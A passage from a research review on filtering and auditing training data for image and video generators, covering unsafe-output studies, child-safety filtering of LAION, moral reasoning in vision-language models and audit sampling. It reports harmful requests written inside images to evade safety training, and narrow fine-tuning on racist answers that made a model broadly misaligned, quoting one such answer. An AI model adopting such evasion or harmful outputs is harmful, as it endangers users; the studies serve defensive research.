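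Stable Diffusion 2 is the best-known case of a filter that removed too much. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the company had used an existing detector to screen the training images for adult content. The model's pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes improved, but the detector "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. A few weeks after version 2, the company released version 2.1, trained further on less strictly filtered data.

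Stability AI still warned that Stable Diffusion 2.1 might draw faces badly and that it struggled with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Generators have since become much better at combining concepts, so removing only the examples of a forbidden combination from the training data probably protects less than it did then.

### How much unsafe output a filter prevents

None of those companies published a controlled measurement of how the amount of unsafe training data affects the output. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues provide one in *No Safe Dose* (2026). They trained several versions of the same image generator on about eight million pictures, changing only the share that a safety classifier had flagged for violence, nudity, hate, self-harm and similar content. This share was 1.2% in the original collection. They removed the flagged images for one model and duplicated them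 for others, then gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, prompts meant to elicit it | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The first small amount of the data did the most harm relative to its size, and raising the share from 5% to 9.6% made little further difference. The data made no difference when people asked for harmless pictures.

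Removing every flagged image cut unsafe output by only about a fifth compared with training on the original collection. To check whether the classifier had missed many unsafe images, the researchers repeated the training with only images that four different classifiers all labeled safe. Over all 10,000 prompts, the rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. When they replaced the original images, which other generators had made, with real images from the web, the rate rose to 23.1%.

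Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model composes unsafe pictures from harmless parts. They base this mainly on ruling out other explanations, and did not test whether removing one of those parts from the training data makes the unsafe combination disappear. The text encoder also has an effect, since replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the rate of unsafe pictures from 16.6% to 9.6%.

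The effect also depended on the kind of harm. Sexual content and nudity in the output rose steadily with the share of unsafe training images, but hate, humiliation and self-harm did not. A model needs training images of nudity to generate it well, but it can produce a humiliating scene using only ordinary people and objects. Filters therefore seem to work best on visually distinctive harms, which are also the easiest to detect.

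Later training weakened the benefit. The researchers tuned each model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. The rate for the model trained without flagged images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and its advantage over the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic in general, including the unsafe ones. Developers of video generators often end training with a similar stage.

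### Filtering out children

The most serious use of concept filtering is to prevent generators from producing sexual images of children. Removing known abuse images isn't enough, because a model could combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing depictions of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

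Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether developers can do this. They compared more than 20 automated detectors. Some estimated ages from faces, while others searched captions or asked a vision-language model about the picture. The test images came from two public collections. CC3M covers many subjects, and every picture in LAION-Face shows a human face.

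The best detector found 93.9% of the images of children in the CC3M sample, but it also flagged 35.0% of the images without any. It combined a vision-language model with a list of 556 words and phrases for children. A similar model without the list found 87.9% and wrongly flagged 10.9%, so the extra six points of recall came with roughly three times as many false alarms. Some of these came from matching parts of words, such as the listed word "brat" in "celebration". A shorter list would miss more images of children, since only about a tenth of their captions contained the word "child" or "children".

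The researchers filtered both collections with this detector. It removed 27% of CC3M but left an estimated 9,800 images of children. Judging by their figures, about three-quarters of the removed images showed no child. In LAION-Face, the detector found only 87.3% of the images of children and missed about 519,000. The most accurate detector for that collection would have needed an estimated 11,920 days to label it.

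They then trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions, using the same starting weights and data order. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. More than 1,100 people judged the results. They conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection if the developer keeps the model private and none if the developer releases it openly.

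The remaining images may explain part of this. They made up roughly 0.6% of the filtered CC3M and 2% of the filtered LAION-Face, which may be above the kind of threshold Okawa and colleagues propose. Creţu and colleagues expect a filter to protect less on a larger collection, because more images slip through. But in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, training on one million images and on eight million gave similar rates of unsafe output when 1.2% of each set was unsafe, so the share of unsafe images mattered more than the number.

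The study used faces with glasses as a stand-in for real abuse material, which is more complex, and this limits what can be inferred from the results. The study also tested filtering alone, whereas companies that keep their models private usually add checks on prompts and outputs.

### What happens to ordinary pictures

Filtering out children also affected pictures the filter was not meant to prevent. Creţu and colleagues gave each model the one-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman" 50 times. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most playground pictures. On CC3M, where more than half of the pictures contain no people, the same filter made no significant difference.

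Mothers looked older after filtering, by about 12 years on CC3M and 9 on LAION-Face. This may be because mothers photographed without young children tend to be older. Women didn't look significantly older, but the model trained on filtered LAION-Face data more often showed them in paintings or another artificial style.

Filtering with a detector that had fewer false alarms didn't solve the problem. On LAION-Face, it largely avoided the change in mothers' ages and the extra stylisation of women. On CC3M, it made playgrounds harder to draw and mothers more stylised, though the first filter hadn't significantly changed either.

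Standard quality scores would have missed most of this damage. Creţu and colleagues also compared the models on a common score for how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, and only two of eight comparisons showed a significant difference. Friedrich and colleagues report that their filter did not measurably reduce quality, but they relied on similar averages. To find out what a filter has damaged, developers should test the concepts that often appear alongside the removed one.

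### What changes with video

A video generator can recombine motion as well as appearance. If a developer deletes every clip of someone hitting a dog, the corpus still contains dogs, angry people and people beating carpets, and the model can take the movement from one clip and the animal from another. *CustomCrafter* (2024) gives some evidence that motion is partly separate from appearance. In the video model it examined, a duck's movement took shape early in denoising, and the paper's method could add a new subject's appearance from still images while preserving the model's ability to generate motion.

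Video generators can also learn from still images. *Video Diffusion Models* (2022) reported benefits from training on images and video together. If a developer filters a concept out of the video but leaves it in the images, the generator can still learn what the concept looks like from the images and learn the movement from other clips.

A generator that also produces sound could pair a threatening voice from a horror film with a picture of a nurse at a bedside, even if no training clip contained both. But a harmful scene that depends on a particular movement or sound requires all of its elements, so a developer has more elements to choose from when deciding what to remove. Threatening voices also appear in drama and news, though, and removing them all would narrow the model in a different way.

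The losses could be larger in video than in still images. Children appear in so many uploaded videos that removing those videos would take out much of the footage in which adults comfort, teach or protect someone. A filter would also have to find children who cross the background for a second, so it would have to check more frames and would probably produce more false alarms. These inferences from still images need to be tested on video.

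It is unclear whether anyone has trained the same video generator with and without such a filter. The available evidence comes from how people use existing models. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted search results for ten families of open video generators on sites where people share models and videos. A few families accounted for most of the explicit material. The researchers argue that developers foreseeably contribute to harm when they train on poorly filtered data, omit other safeguards and release the model openly.

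The counts can't isolate the effect of filtering, because the families also differ in quality and popularity. On one site, a single family accounted for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the others, so its dominance mostly reflects how many people use it. In the discussion forums the researchers searched, the same family accounted for 40% of the results in explicit forums and 16% in the others, a gap that popularity alone doesn't explain.

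## How far images and footage shift judgment and conduct

Deleting footage from the training data mainly shows what a generator can still depict without it. To find out whether footage changes how a model tends to behave, researchers have to vary the footage it is trained on and then test it in other situations. The few studies that resemble this mostly fine-tune an already trained model on still images, or test a model without training it.

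### Threatening pictures that made models more cautious

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four finished models that take in still images and answer in text. They had GPT-4o-mini turn abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, such as dark rooms with warning signs and surveillance cameras. An image generator then drew 700 of these scenes. They trained the models on 4,200 plain questions and answers about the pictures, with questions such as "What does this image show?" The answers described the scenes without warning of danger or refusing anything.

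The researchers then sent the models harmful requests, including some written inside images to evade safety training. Before tuning, 38.8% to 68.7% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and afterwards 14.2% to 23.8% did. That is about as good as tuning on 2,000 examples that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and the models refused fewer harmless questions (2% to 3%, compared with 9% to 13%).

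According to the researchers, a model adopts the outlook its training data implies, and threatening pictures imply vigilance. But this theory could also predict the opposite, since a model shown menacing machines might learn to be menacing. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, text about misaligned AIs did make models more misaligned before post-training. Perhaps the four models had already learned in post-training to be careful around danger, and the pictures made them apply that lesson more often. If so, the result is weak evidence of what a model would learn from the same pictures in pretraining.

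The wording of the answers may also have caused part of the effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the descriptions used to make the pictures, so the descriptions' gloomy vocabulary could have carried over. Tuning on text alone worked less well, but that text was safety data, not the same answers without the pictures. The researchers also replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 and two other stronger models and got weaker effects. They attribute the difference to GPT-4o-mini's short, concrete picture descriptions, but whichever model described the pictures also wrote the answers, so the answers could also explain it.

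Yang, Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside one tuned model that was associated with words such as "warning" and "refuse". Adding this pattern to the original model made attacks fail more often, and removing it from the tuned model made them succeed more often. The tuning therefore changed more than the model's phrasing. Researchers could test whether pictures or words caused the change by tuning one copy on the answers alone and another on similar questions about cheerful pictures.

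### Harmful answers about ordinary faces

Gulati and Raval (2026) did almost the reverse in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, pairing ordinary photographs with harmful text. They used 1,500 examples to fine-tune Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google that had already been post-trained. Each example had a photograph of a face, a loaded question and a racist answer. In one, the question is whether a Black teenager is already involved in street crime, and the answer claims that gangs recruited him before he was 12.

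They then asked the model 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions, all on other subjects. The model answered each question three times. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely misaligned), and the researchers kept the worst of the three scores for each question.

| Model | Questions with pictures | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with a large add-on (rank 128) | 70.7 | 41.2 |
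| Tuned with a small add-on (rank 8) | 39.1 | 1.2 |

The add-on is a set of small matrices trained alongside the model's original weights, and its rank limits how much tuning can change the model. Before tuning, the model scored 1.4 on questions with pictures. A developer who tested the rank 8 model only in text would have concluded that the tuning had done no harm.

The gap doesn't prove that pictures corrupt a model more than text does. Every tuning example included a picture, so the picture questions were closer to the training, and the two tests also used different questions. The harm in those examples was in the answers, and the photographs seem to have acted as a cue for repeating it.

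Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the tuning examples were harmful. That score and its margin of error are identical to the rank 8 model's, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Further tuning on harmless answers reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

### Moral choices that change with the format

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained nothing. They gave six finished models the same moral dilemmas in three formats:

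- In the text format, the model read a short description of the dilemma.
- In the image format, it saw a still picture, drawn like a scene from a video game, with the description written inside it.
- In the caption format, it first described that picture and copied out the writing, then decided from its own notes.

The difference between text and caption measures the effect of extra detail, and the difference between caption and image is meant to measure the effect of seeing the scene.

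One set of dilemmas varied how many people an action would save and how many it would kill. Given the dilemmas as text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when the action would save one person and kill ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and kill one. With pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time, however many people would be saved or killed. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model with little safety training, acted about 10% of the time in text and nearly always with pictures.

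Other dilemmas tested whether the model would harm one person as a means of saving others, or act for its own benefit. Each feature's effect is the change it caused in the log odds of acting, so a negative number means the feature made the model more reluctant to act.

| Feature of the dilemma | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | Llama 3.2 90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
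| Benefit to the model | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Pictures also weakened the models' preferences between groups, such as saving the young over the old or civilians over criminals. When the researchers varied the numbers and the characters together, the characters accounted for 95% of the explained influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with pictures, compared with 58% with captions. This is compatible with weaker preferences because the characters' share of the total can rise while their effect shrinks, provided the effect of the numbers shrinks more.

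The models could read the text in the images almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the gap between formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent across formats, which suggests that developers can reduce the gap. All six models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Yang, Xu and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the gap: the models' vision encoders learned biases from uncurated web images, safety training covers mostly text, and a striking picture prompts a model to react to what it sees instead of reasoning. Each would produce much the same gap, but the safety-training explanation has some direct support, because Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when given text or captions but almost never when given pictures.

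The format could also matter. In the caption format, the model writes out the facts before it chooses, which may help it reason. A scene that looks like a video game may also seem less serious than a written account of people dying.

The study therefore shows a gap between formats in finished models, but it does not show that pretraining images caused the gap, let alone pretraining footage, because the six models differ in size, design, training data and safety training. The same limit applies to the gap between American and Chinese clips in VideoNorms. To test the cause, researchers would have to give models of the same design the same safety training and vary only the images or footage used in pretraining.

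### What the footage supplies and what preference tuning adds

For video generators, the best evidence comes from the gender measurements by Cai and colleagues, which separate pretraining from post-training. The score is

$$\text{PBS} = \frac{N_{\text{men}} - N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}} + N_{\text{women}}}$$

where each $N$ is a count of depictions, so the share of men is $(1 + \text{PBS})/2$. The prompts described "a person" doing one of 42 things, such as baking or driving, and named an ethnicity but not a gender.

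| Stage | Score | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Training clips (WebVid-10M) | −0.11 | 45% |
| ModelScope, a generator before preference tuning | +0.48 | 74% |
| VideoCrafter2, another generator before preference tuning | +0.76 | 88% |
| Faster version of VideoCrafter2, before preference tuning | +0.80 | 90% |
| The same, tuned with the scorer HPSv2.0 | +0.91 | 96% |
| The same, tuned with the scorer PickScore | +0.37 | 69% |
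| The same, tuned with the scorer HPSv2.1 | +0.23 | 61% |

The researchers suspect that the generators' bias towards men came from the still-image models they were built on. Preference tuning then shifted the gender balance by up to 29 percentage points. The shift depended on the scorer, a model that rates pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them. One scorer, HPSv2.0, gave clearly higher scores to pictures of men, and tuning with it also raised the share of videos in which the person's apparent gender never changed, from 88.5% to 98.3%.

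Cai and colleagues then ran a controlled test using 2.94 million pairs of still images, one of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They trained one scorer to prefer the man in every pair and another to prefer the woman, then used each scorer to tune a copy of the same video generator. The copy tuned with the first scorer showed men 98% of the time, and the other copy showed men 65% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of preference data can change a video generator's dispositions, even when the preferences concern only still images.

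The researchers argue that a neutral scorer would reinforce a generator's existing bias, so a developer needs one biased the other way. Their own results cast doubt on this. HPSv2.1 was nearly neutral between men and women, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men from 90% to 61%. But when a different team tuned VideoCrafter2 with HPSv2.1 and two other models, the share of men rose from 88% to 92%.

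The study's ethnicity scores are harder to interpret. Each score is a group's distance from an equal share, supposedly one-seventh because there are seven groups. But some scores are lower than minus one-seventh, which would require a negative number of videos. The scores make sense if the equal share was instead one divided by the number of groups that appeared. On that reading, when the prompt named no ethnicity, white people appeared in about 89% of the videos before tuning and 87% to 93% afterwards. Their dominance therefore hardly changed, although the published scores suggest that two of the scorers greatly reduced it.

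All of this concerns who appears in a video. The researchers didn't measure whether preference tuning makes those people kinder, ruder or more violent.

### Tracing a motion back to its clips

Data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced a given output. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) present Motive, which does this for motion in video. They applied it to the clips used to fine-tune a pretrained generator, not to its pretraining data.

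The method relies on gradients. The gradient for a clip, $g_n$, has one number for each of the model's parameters, and shows how the model's error on that clip would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training on the clip moves the parameters a small step, of size $\eta$, against its gradient. The error on another video $q$, such as one of a bouncing ball, then changes by about

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_q \cdot g_n$$

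If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on the clip makes the model better at the bouncing ball. Motive ranks clips by the cosine similarity of the gradients, so that a clip doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

On its own, this would often pick out clips that share a background with the query. Motive therefore tracks how far each part of the picture moves and weights the error there from 0 (the least movement) to 1 (the most) before computing the gradient. It also corrects for clip length, because longer clips otherwise rank higher. The software compresses each gradient from 1.4 billion numbers to 512, which changes the ranking somewhat. The correlation with the uncompressed ranking is 0.75.

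The researchers made 50 query videos of ten motions, including rolling, floating and stretching. They ranked 10,000 clips, fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on the top tenth, and measured how often its videos contained substantial movement.

| Clips used for tuning | Videos with substantial movement |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Random tenth | 41.3% |
| All 10,000 | 42.0% |
| Top tenth, without the motion weights | 43.8% |
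| Top tenth, with the motion weights | 47.6% |

In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the motion in Motive's version to the untuned model's 74.1% of the time. Its advantage over the version without motion weights was smaller, at 46.9% to 33.1%, with the rest tied. The most influential tenth of clips had only 4.3% more movement than the least influential tenth, so Motive wasn't simply selecting the clips with the most movement.

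Tracing a social behaviour would be harder. Suppose a generator tends to show bystanders ignoring someone who falls, and a developer wants to know which clips taught it this. Motive's weights would emphasise the fall and play down the people standing still, who are the ones that matter. The developer could instead make two versions of the query video that differ only in whether the bystanders help, $q_{\text{ignore}}$ and $q_{\text{help}}$, and score each clip by the difference:

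$$S_n = \cos(g_n, g_{\text{ignore}}) - \cos(g_n, g_{\text{help}})$$

Much of the influence of the street, the clothes and the fall would then cancel out. The clips with high scores would be those that train the model to expect indifference. Nobody has shown that this works, and the developer would need many pairs of queries to avoid finding clips that merely resemble one of the queries.

The search would also have to cover pretraining. Motive took about 150 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to process 10,000 clips, or 54 seconds per clip. Each new query then took another 54 seconds. At that rate, processing the 200 million clips that NVIDIA kept for its world models would take three million hours on one chip, or about 12 days on 10,000 chips. A larger generator would take longer. The clips' influence also changes during training, so the developer might have to repeat the work on copies of the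 model saved at several points.

Even then, the ranking would only be an estimate. To check it, the developer would have to remove the top-ranked clips, retrain the model and see whether the bystanders in its videos became more helpful. If the habit came from millions of clips that each had a tiny influence, removing the top few thousand might change nothing. The habit could also come from the text encoder, which Motive doesn't examine.

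### The missing experiment

None of these studies pretrained models on footage that differed only in how people behave. An experiment that did so would need at least two corpora, identical except for the, say, 1% of clips in which somebody needs help. The people nearby would help in the first corpus and walk past in the second. A third corpus, with similar scenes in which nobody needs help in place of that 1%, could show which of the other two had changed the model.

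The two kinds of clip would have to match in everything else, including setting, lighting, amount of movement, sound quality and the age, gender and ethnicity of the people. Otherwise, a model trained on helpful people in sunny parks and indifferent people in dark streets might learn from the difference in setting instead of the difference in behaviour.

The captions should also be identical in both corpora and stop before the outcome, as in "a man drops his shopping on a busy pavement". Any difference between the trained models would then come from the footage. A second pair of corpora, with captions that mention the outcome, would show how much the words add to the footage's effect.

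Researchers could try to find matching clips automatically. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) describe a classifier trained on photographs rated by 2,716 people. It labels still images as showing virtue, vice or neither on five moral dimensions, such as care and fairness. When they ran it on ten million web images, they found few morally charged ones, and most of those were mild. A classifier for still images would also have trouble with conduct that takes several seconds to unfold, so people would have to check the clips it selects.

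Filming actors would give closer matches, because the same people could perform both endings in the same place. One percent of a ten-million-clip corpus is 100,000 clips, which at eight seconds per clip would require about 220 hours of footage for each ending. Several cameras would reduce the acting time, but ten views of one performance would teach a model less than ten different performances.

The researchers would train one generator on each corpus, with the same design, text encoder, starting weights and order of clips. They would then give each generator prompts that leave the outcome open, and raters who don't know which generator made a video would record whether anyone helps. Some prompts should repeat situations from the footage, and others should describe new ones, such as a lost child in a station, because a disposition has to carry over to situations the model hasn't seen. The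 researchers should also prompt the generators explicitly for each ending. If a generator can't show people helping even then, it lacks a capability, and its other results are weak evidence about its disposition.

To test judgment, the researchers could train a video-language model on each corpus and ask each model what a bystander should do, once with a clip and once in text alone. If the models' answers differed only when the question came with a clip, the footage would have changed how the models interpret a scene but not the opinions they give in text.

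To detect a difference between one generator that shows help in 50% of its videos and another that shows it in 60%, the researchers would need about 390 videos from each, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. They would also need several training runs on each corpus, because two runs on the same footage can differ by chance. They could also vary something simple, such as the colour of the umbrellas, to check that the experiment can detect a difference at all. If the generators didn't reproduce that difference, failing to find an effect on helping would be only weak evidence that there is none.

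All the generators would then go through identical post-training, and the researchers would repeat the tests. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two generators' rates of help before post-training and $h_1'$ and $h_2'$ are the rates afterwards, the share of the effect that survives is

$$\frac{h_1' - h_2'}{h_1 - h_2}$$

For example, if the rates were 60% and 40% before and 70% and 65% after, a quarter of the effect would remain. The possible results would lead to different advice for developers:

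| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A gap in new situations that survives post-training | Choose pretraining footage partly for the conduct it shows |
| A gap in new situations that post-training removes | Concentrate on post-training, unless the pretrained model will be released |
| A gap only in situations from the footage | The model learned particular scenes, not a general disposition |
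| No gap in helping, but a clear one in umbrella colour | Conduct in 1% of the footage has little effect, though a larger share might |

The post-training in the first test shouldn't favour either outcome. A second test could use preference data that rewards the opposite behaviour, to see how easily later tuning reverses the footage's effect. Cai and colleagues changed the share of men by 33 percentage points just by reversing the preferences in their image pairs, so an effect of pretraining footage could disappear in the second test even if it persisted in the first.

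## How a corpus too large to watch can be audited

Nobody can watch 100 million clips, so an auditor has to watch a sample and estimate what the rest shows, or run software over everything and accept its mistakes. Developers can do this with their own footage, but outsiders can audit only published datasets. Most published audits concern still images.

The contents of a dataset partly predict the behavior of models trained on it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories. A straight-line fit to those counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the images, CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

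### Five methods and their costs

| Method | Cost for 100 million clips | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People watch a random sample | 28 hours for 10,000 clips | Most rare content |
| A classifier checks every clip | About 49,000 hours on one chip, at SafeLens's average speed | Whatever the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Embedding search | One embedding per clip, then little for each query | Distinctions that the embedding model never learned |
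| Hash matching | One or more hashes per file | Material that nobody has listed |
| Metadata counts | Little, because the software reads only text and numbers | Whatever the titles, tags and dates leave out |

Assuming a chip rents for $5 an hour, one pass with the classifier would cost about $244,000. A question that the classifier doesn't cover would require another pass. A company that trains large video generators can afford this, but many university groups can't.

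### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers watch 10,000 clips chosen at random and find nothing harmful. If a share $p$ of the corpus is harmful, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ clips is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 10,000 clips, $p$ is about 0.03%, so a corpus of 100 million could still contain 30,000 harmful clips. To lower that limit to 1,000, the reviewers would have to watch 300,000 clips and find nothing harmful, which would take 833 hours. The formula also assumes that they recognise every harmful clip they see. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

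Random samples work much better for common behaviour. With a sample of 10,000 clips, an auditor can estimate to within one percentage point the share of clips that show a common behaviour such as people talking to each other. If 1% of clips show somebody who needs help, the sample will contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate to within ten percentage points how often bystanders help. That estimate is rough, but it would reveal a corpus in which hardly anyone helps. A developer could do this in a week, and everyday conduct may matter more to a model's dispositions than very rare footage.

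Auditors can estimate what a large corpus contains from a random sample. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion captioned images behind the DataComp benchmark. They searched the text in the images for keywords and found 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters. Of those they could download, 805 were legible and not obviously fake, and they matched 168 of these to real people with an online presence. From this they estimated that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, because this method would have missed résumés without the keywords and people without public profiles.

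### Looking where harm is likely

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The strata could be languages, platforms or ranges of a classifier's score. A language that makes up 0.1% of the corpus would supply only about ten clips in a random sample of 10,000, but an auditor can decide to watch 1,000. To estimate the total number of harmful clips, the auditor scales up each result by the size of its stratum:

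$$\hat{N} = \sum_h N_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of clips in stratum $h$, $n_h$ is the number watched and $k_h$ is the number found to be harmful.

When the strata come from a classifier's scores, its mistakes don't bias the estimate, because people judge the sampled clips. In the earlier example, 100,000 of 100 million clips are harmful, and a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags about 2.1 million clips. The table compares a simple random sample with one split evenly between flagged and unflagged clips.

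| Clips watched | Harmful clips the reviewers would expect to find | 95% range for the number of harmful clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the whole corpus | 10 | 48,000 to 184,000 |
| 5,000 flagged | 227 | 83,000 to 107,000 among the flagged clips |
| 5,000 unflagged | Most likely none | Up to 59,000 among the unflagged clips |

The count from the flagged half is much more precise, and most of the remaining uncertainty is in the unflagged half. An auditor who skipped the unflagged clips would not learn what the detector misses. It is tempting to skip them because most reviewers who watched 5,000 would find nothing.

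### How researchers found illegal images in LAION-5B

The nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched it for child sexual abuse material. He describes the work in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

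An outside party had told the observatory about suspicious images. Thiel's team submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with a database of known abuse images, and got no matches. The team then submitted images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, along with others chosen by keyword, and some of these matched. The service accepted about five images a second by default, so checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken 37 years.

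The team then ran an embedding search from each match. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one segment of the dataset returned 2,773 further candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, or 4.5%. That is tens of thousands of times the rate at which the team found suspected images in the dataset as a whole.

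*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the full method, which also used exact hashes and a classifier that could recognise new material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the method found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million images in the dataset. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of including even one of them.

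The report calls its count a "significant undercount", as IT World Canada notes, partly because hash lists are incomplete and some images had gone offline. Thiel guessed in the interview that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) explains how it removed the links without opening them. In early 2023 it had computed a hash of every image, so that users could tell if an attacker had replaced the file behind a link. It compared these hashes with 16.2 million from two child-protection organisations and with others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matches.

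If LAION had deleted only those links, anyone with both versions of the dataset could have compared them and obtained a list of suspected abuse images. LAION hid the links by also removing about 65 million others that its classifier and keyword lists had marked as suspicious.

The figure of 2,236 links covers only material that the organisations already knew about by July 2024. Because the hashes were exact, it is an upper bound only on links that led to identical copies of listed files, and the number that led to illegal images could be higher. LAION nonetheless calls the figure a strict upper bound and says it refutes much larger estimates.

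LAION acknowledges that filters alone aren't reliable enough and advises other dataset makers to use hash lists. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all said in early 2026 that they check their training data for this material, according to The Star.

### Errors outside the margin of error

For legal material, auditors usually have to rely on a classifier's judgment. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, measured whether hateful content became more common as LAION's datasets grew. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. From each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, they took 100,000 captions and ran a language model that scores text as hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions with at least one score above 0.5:

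$$\text{HCR} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(h_i, t_i, a_i) > 0.5\big]$$

Here $h_i$, $t_i$ and $a_i$ are the three scores for caption $i$. The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one. The researchers report an increase of about 12%, measured from the top of the first confidence interval to the bottom of the second.

The increase is too large to be chance, but the dataset's larger size may not have caused it, because LAION had also lowered the minimum similarity it required between a caption and its image from 0.3 to 0.28. The classifier also makes mistakes. It gave one caption in the sample, a joke asking readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, a score of 0.517 for aggression, so the caption counted towards the rate.

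The measure also covers only captions. LAION's classifier for unsafe images removed some of the hateful text, but the researchers still found captions about sexual violence attached to inoffensive pictures. A video audit that checked only frames would likewise miss hateful text attached to inoffensive footage.

An auditor also cannot assume that a smaller dataset represents a larger one collected in a similar way. Applying even the top of the LAION-400M range to LAION-2B-en would have given 7.1 million hateful captions, at least 800,000 too few.

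A longer version of the paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), compares models of the same design trained on the two datasets. With the larger dataset, the models' tendency to associate faces with the label "criminal" rose fivefold for Black men and doubled for Black women. This links the training data to the models' bias, but the captions that counted as hateful may not be the cause, because the datasets also differed in many other ways.

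Classifiers can disagree by far more than the published margin of error. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, analysed 79,902 faces from the cleaned dataset and calculated a margin of 0.51 percentage points for their smaller sample. But one classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, while another labelled more than 70% male. The margin covers only random sampling error. To correct for a classifier's errors, an auditor needs to have people label a random part of the sample, then estimate how often the classifier is wrong for each group.

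### What one video dataset's makers checked

No published audit of the footage in a large video corpus seems to go as far as the audits of LAION. Longpre and colleagues traced where public video datasets came from, which is a different question. Some dataset makers publish their own checks. *VidChapters-7M* (Yang, Nagrani and colleagues, 2023) describes 817,076 YouTube videos, totaling about 307,000 hours, that their uploaders had divided into titled chapters.

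The paper includes a datasheet, a standard set of questions about what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it. The researchers ran one classifier on frames taken once a second and another on the words.

| What the software checked | Videos tagged | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, for pornographic or sexualised content | 5,716 | 0.70% |
| Speech transcripts, for toxic language | 1,368 | 0.17% |
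| Chapter titles, for toxic language | 355 | 0.04% |

The researchers kept the tagged videos so that others could study them. For everything else, they relied on YouTube to remove offensive content under its rules because, as they explain in the datasheet, they couldn't check every video by hand. None of the three checks covered visible bullying or violence, or a threatening tone of voice.

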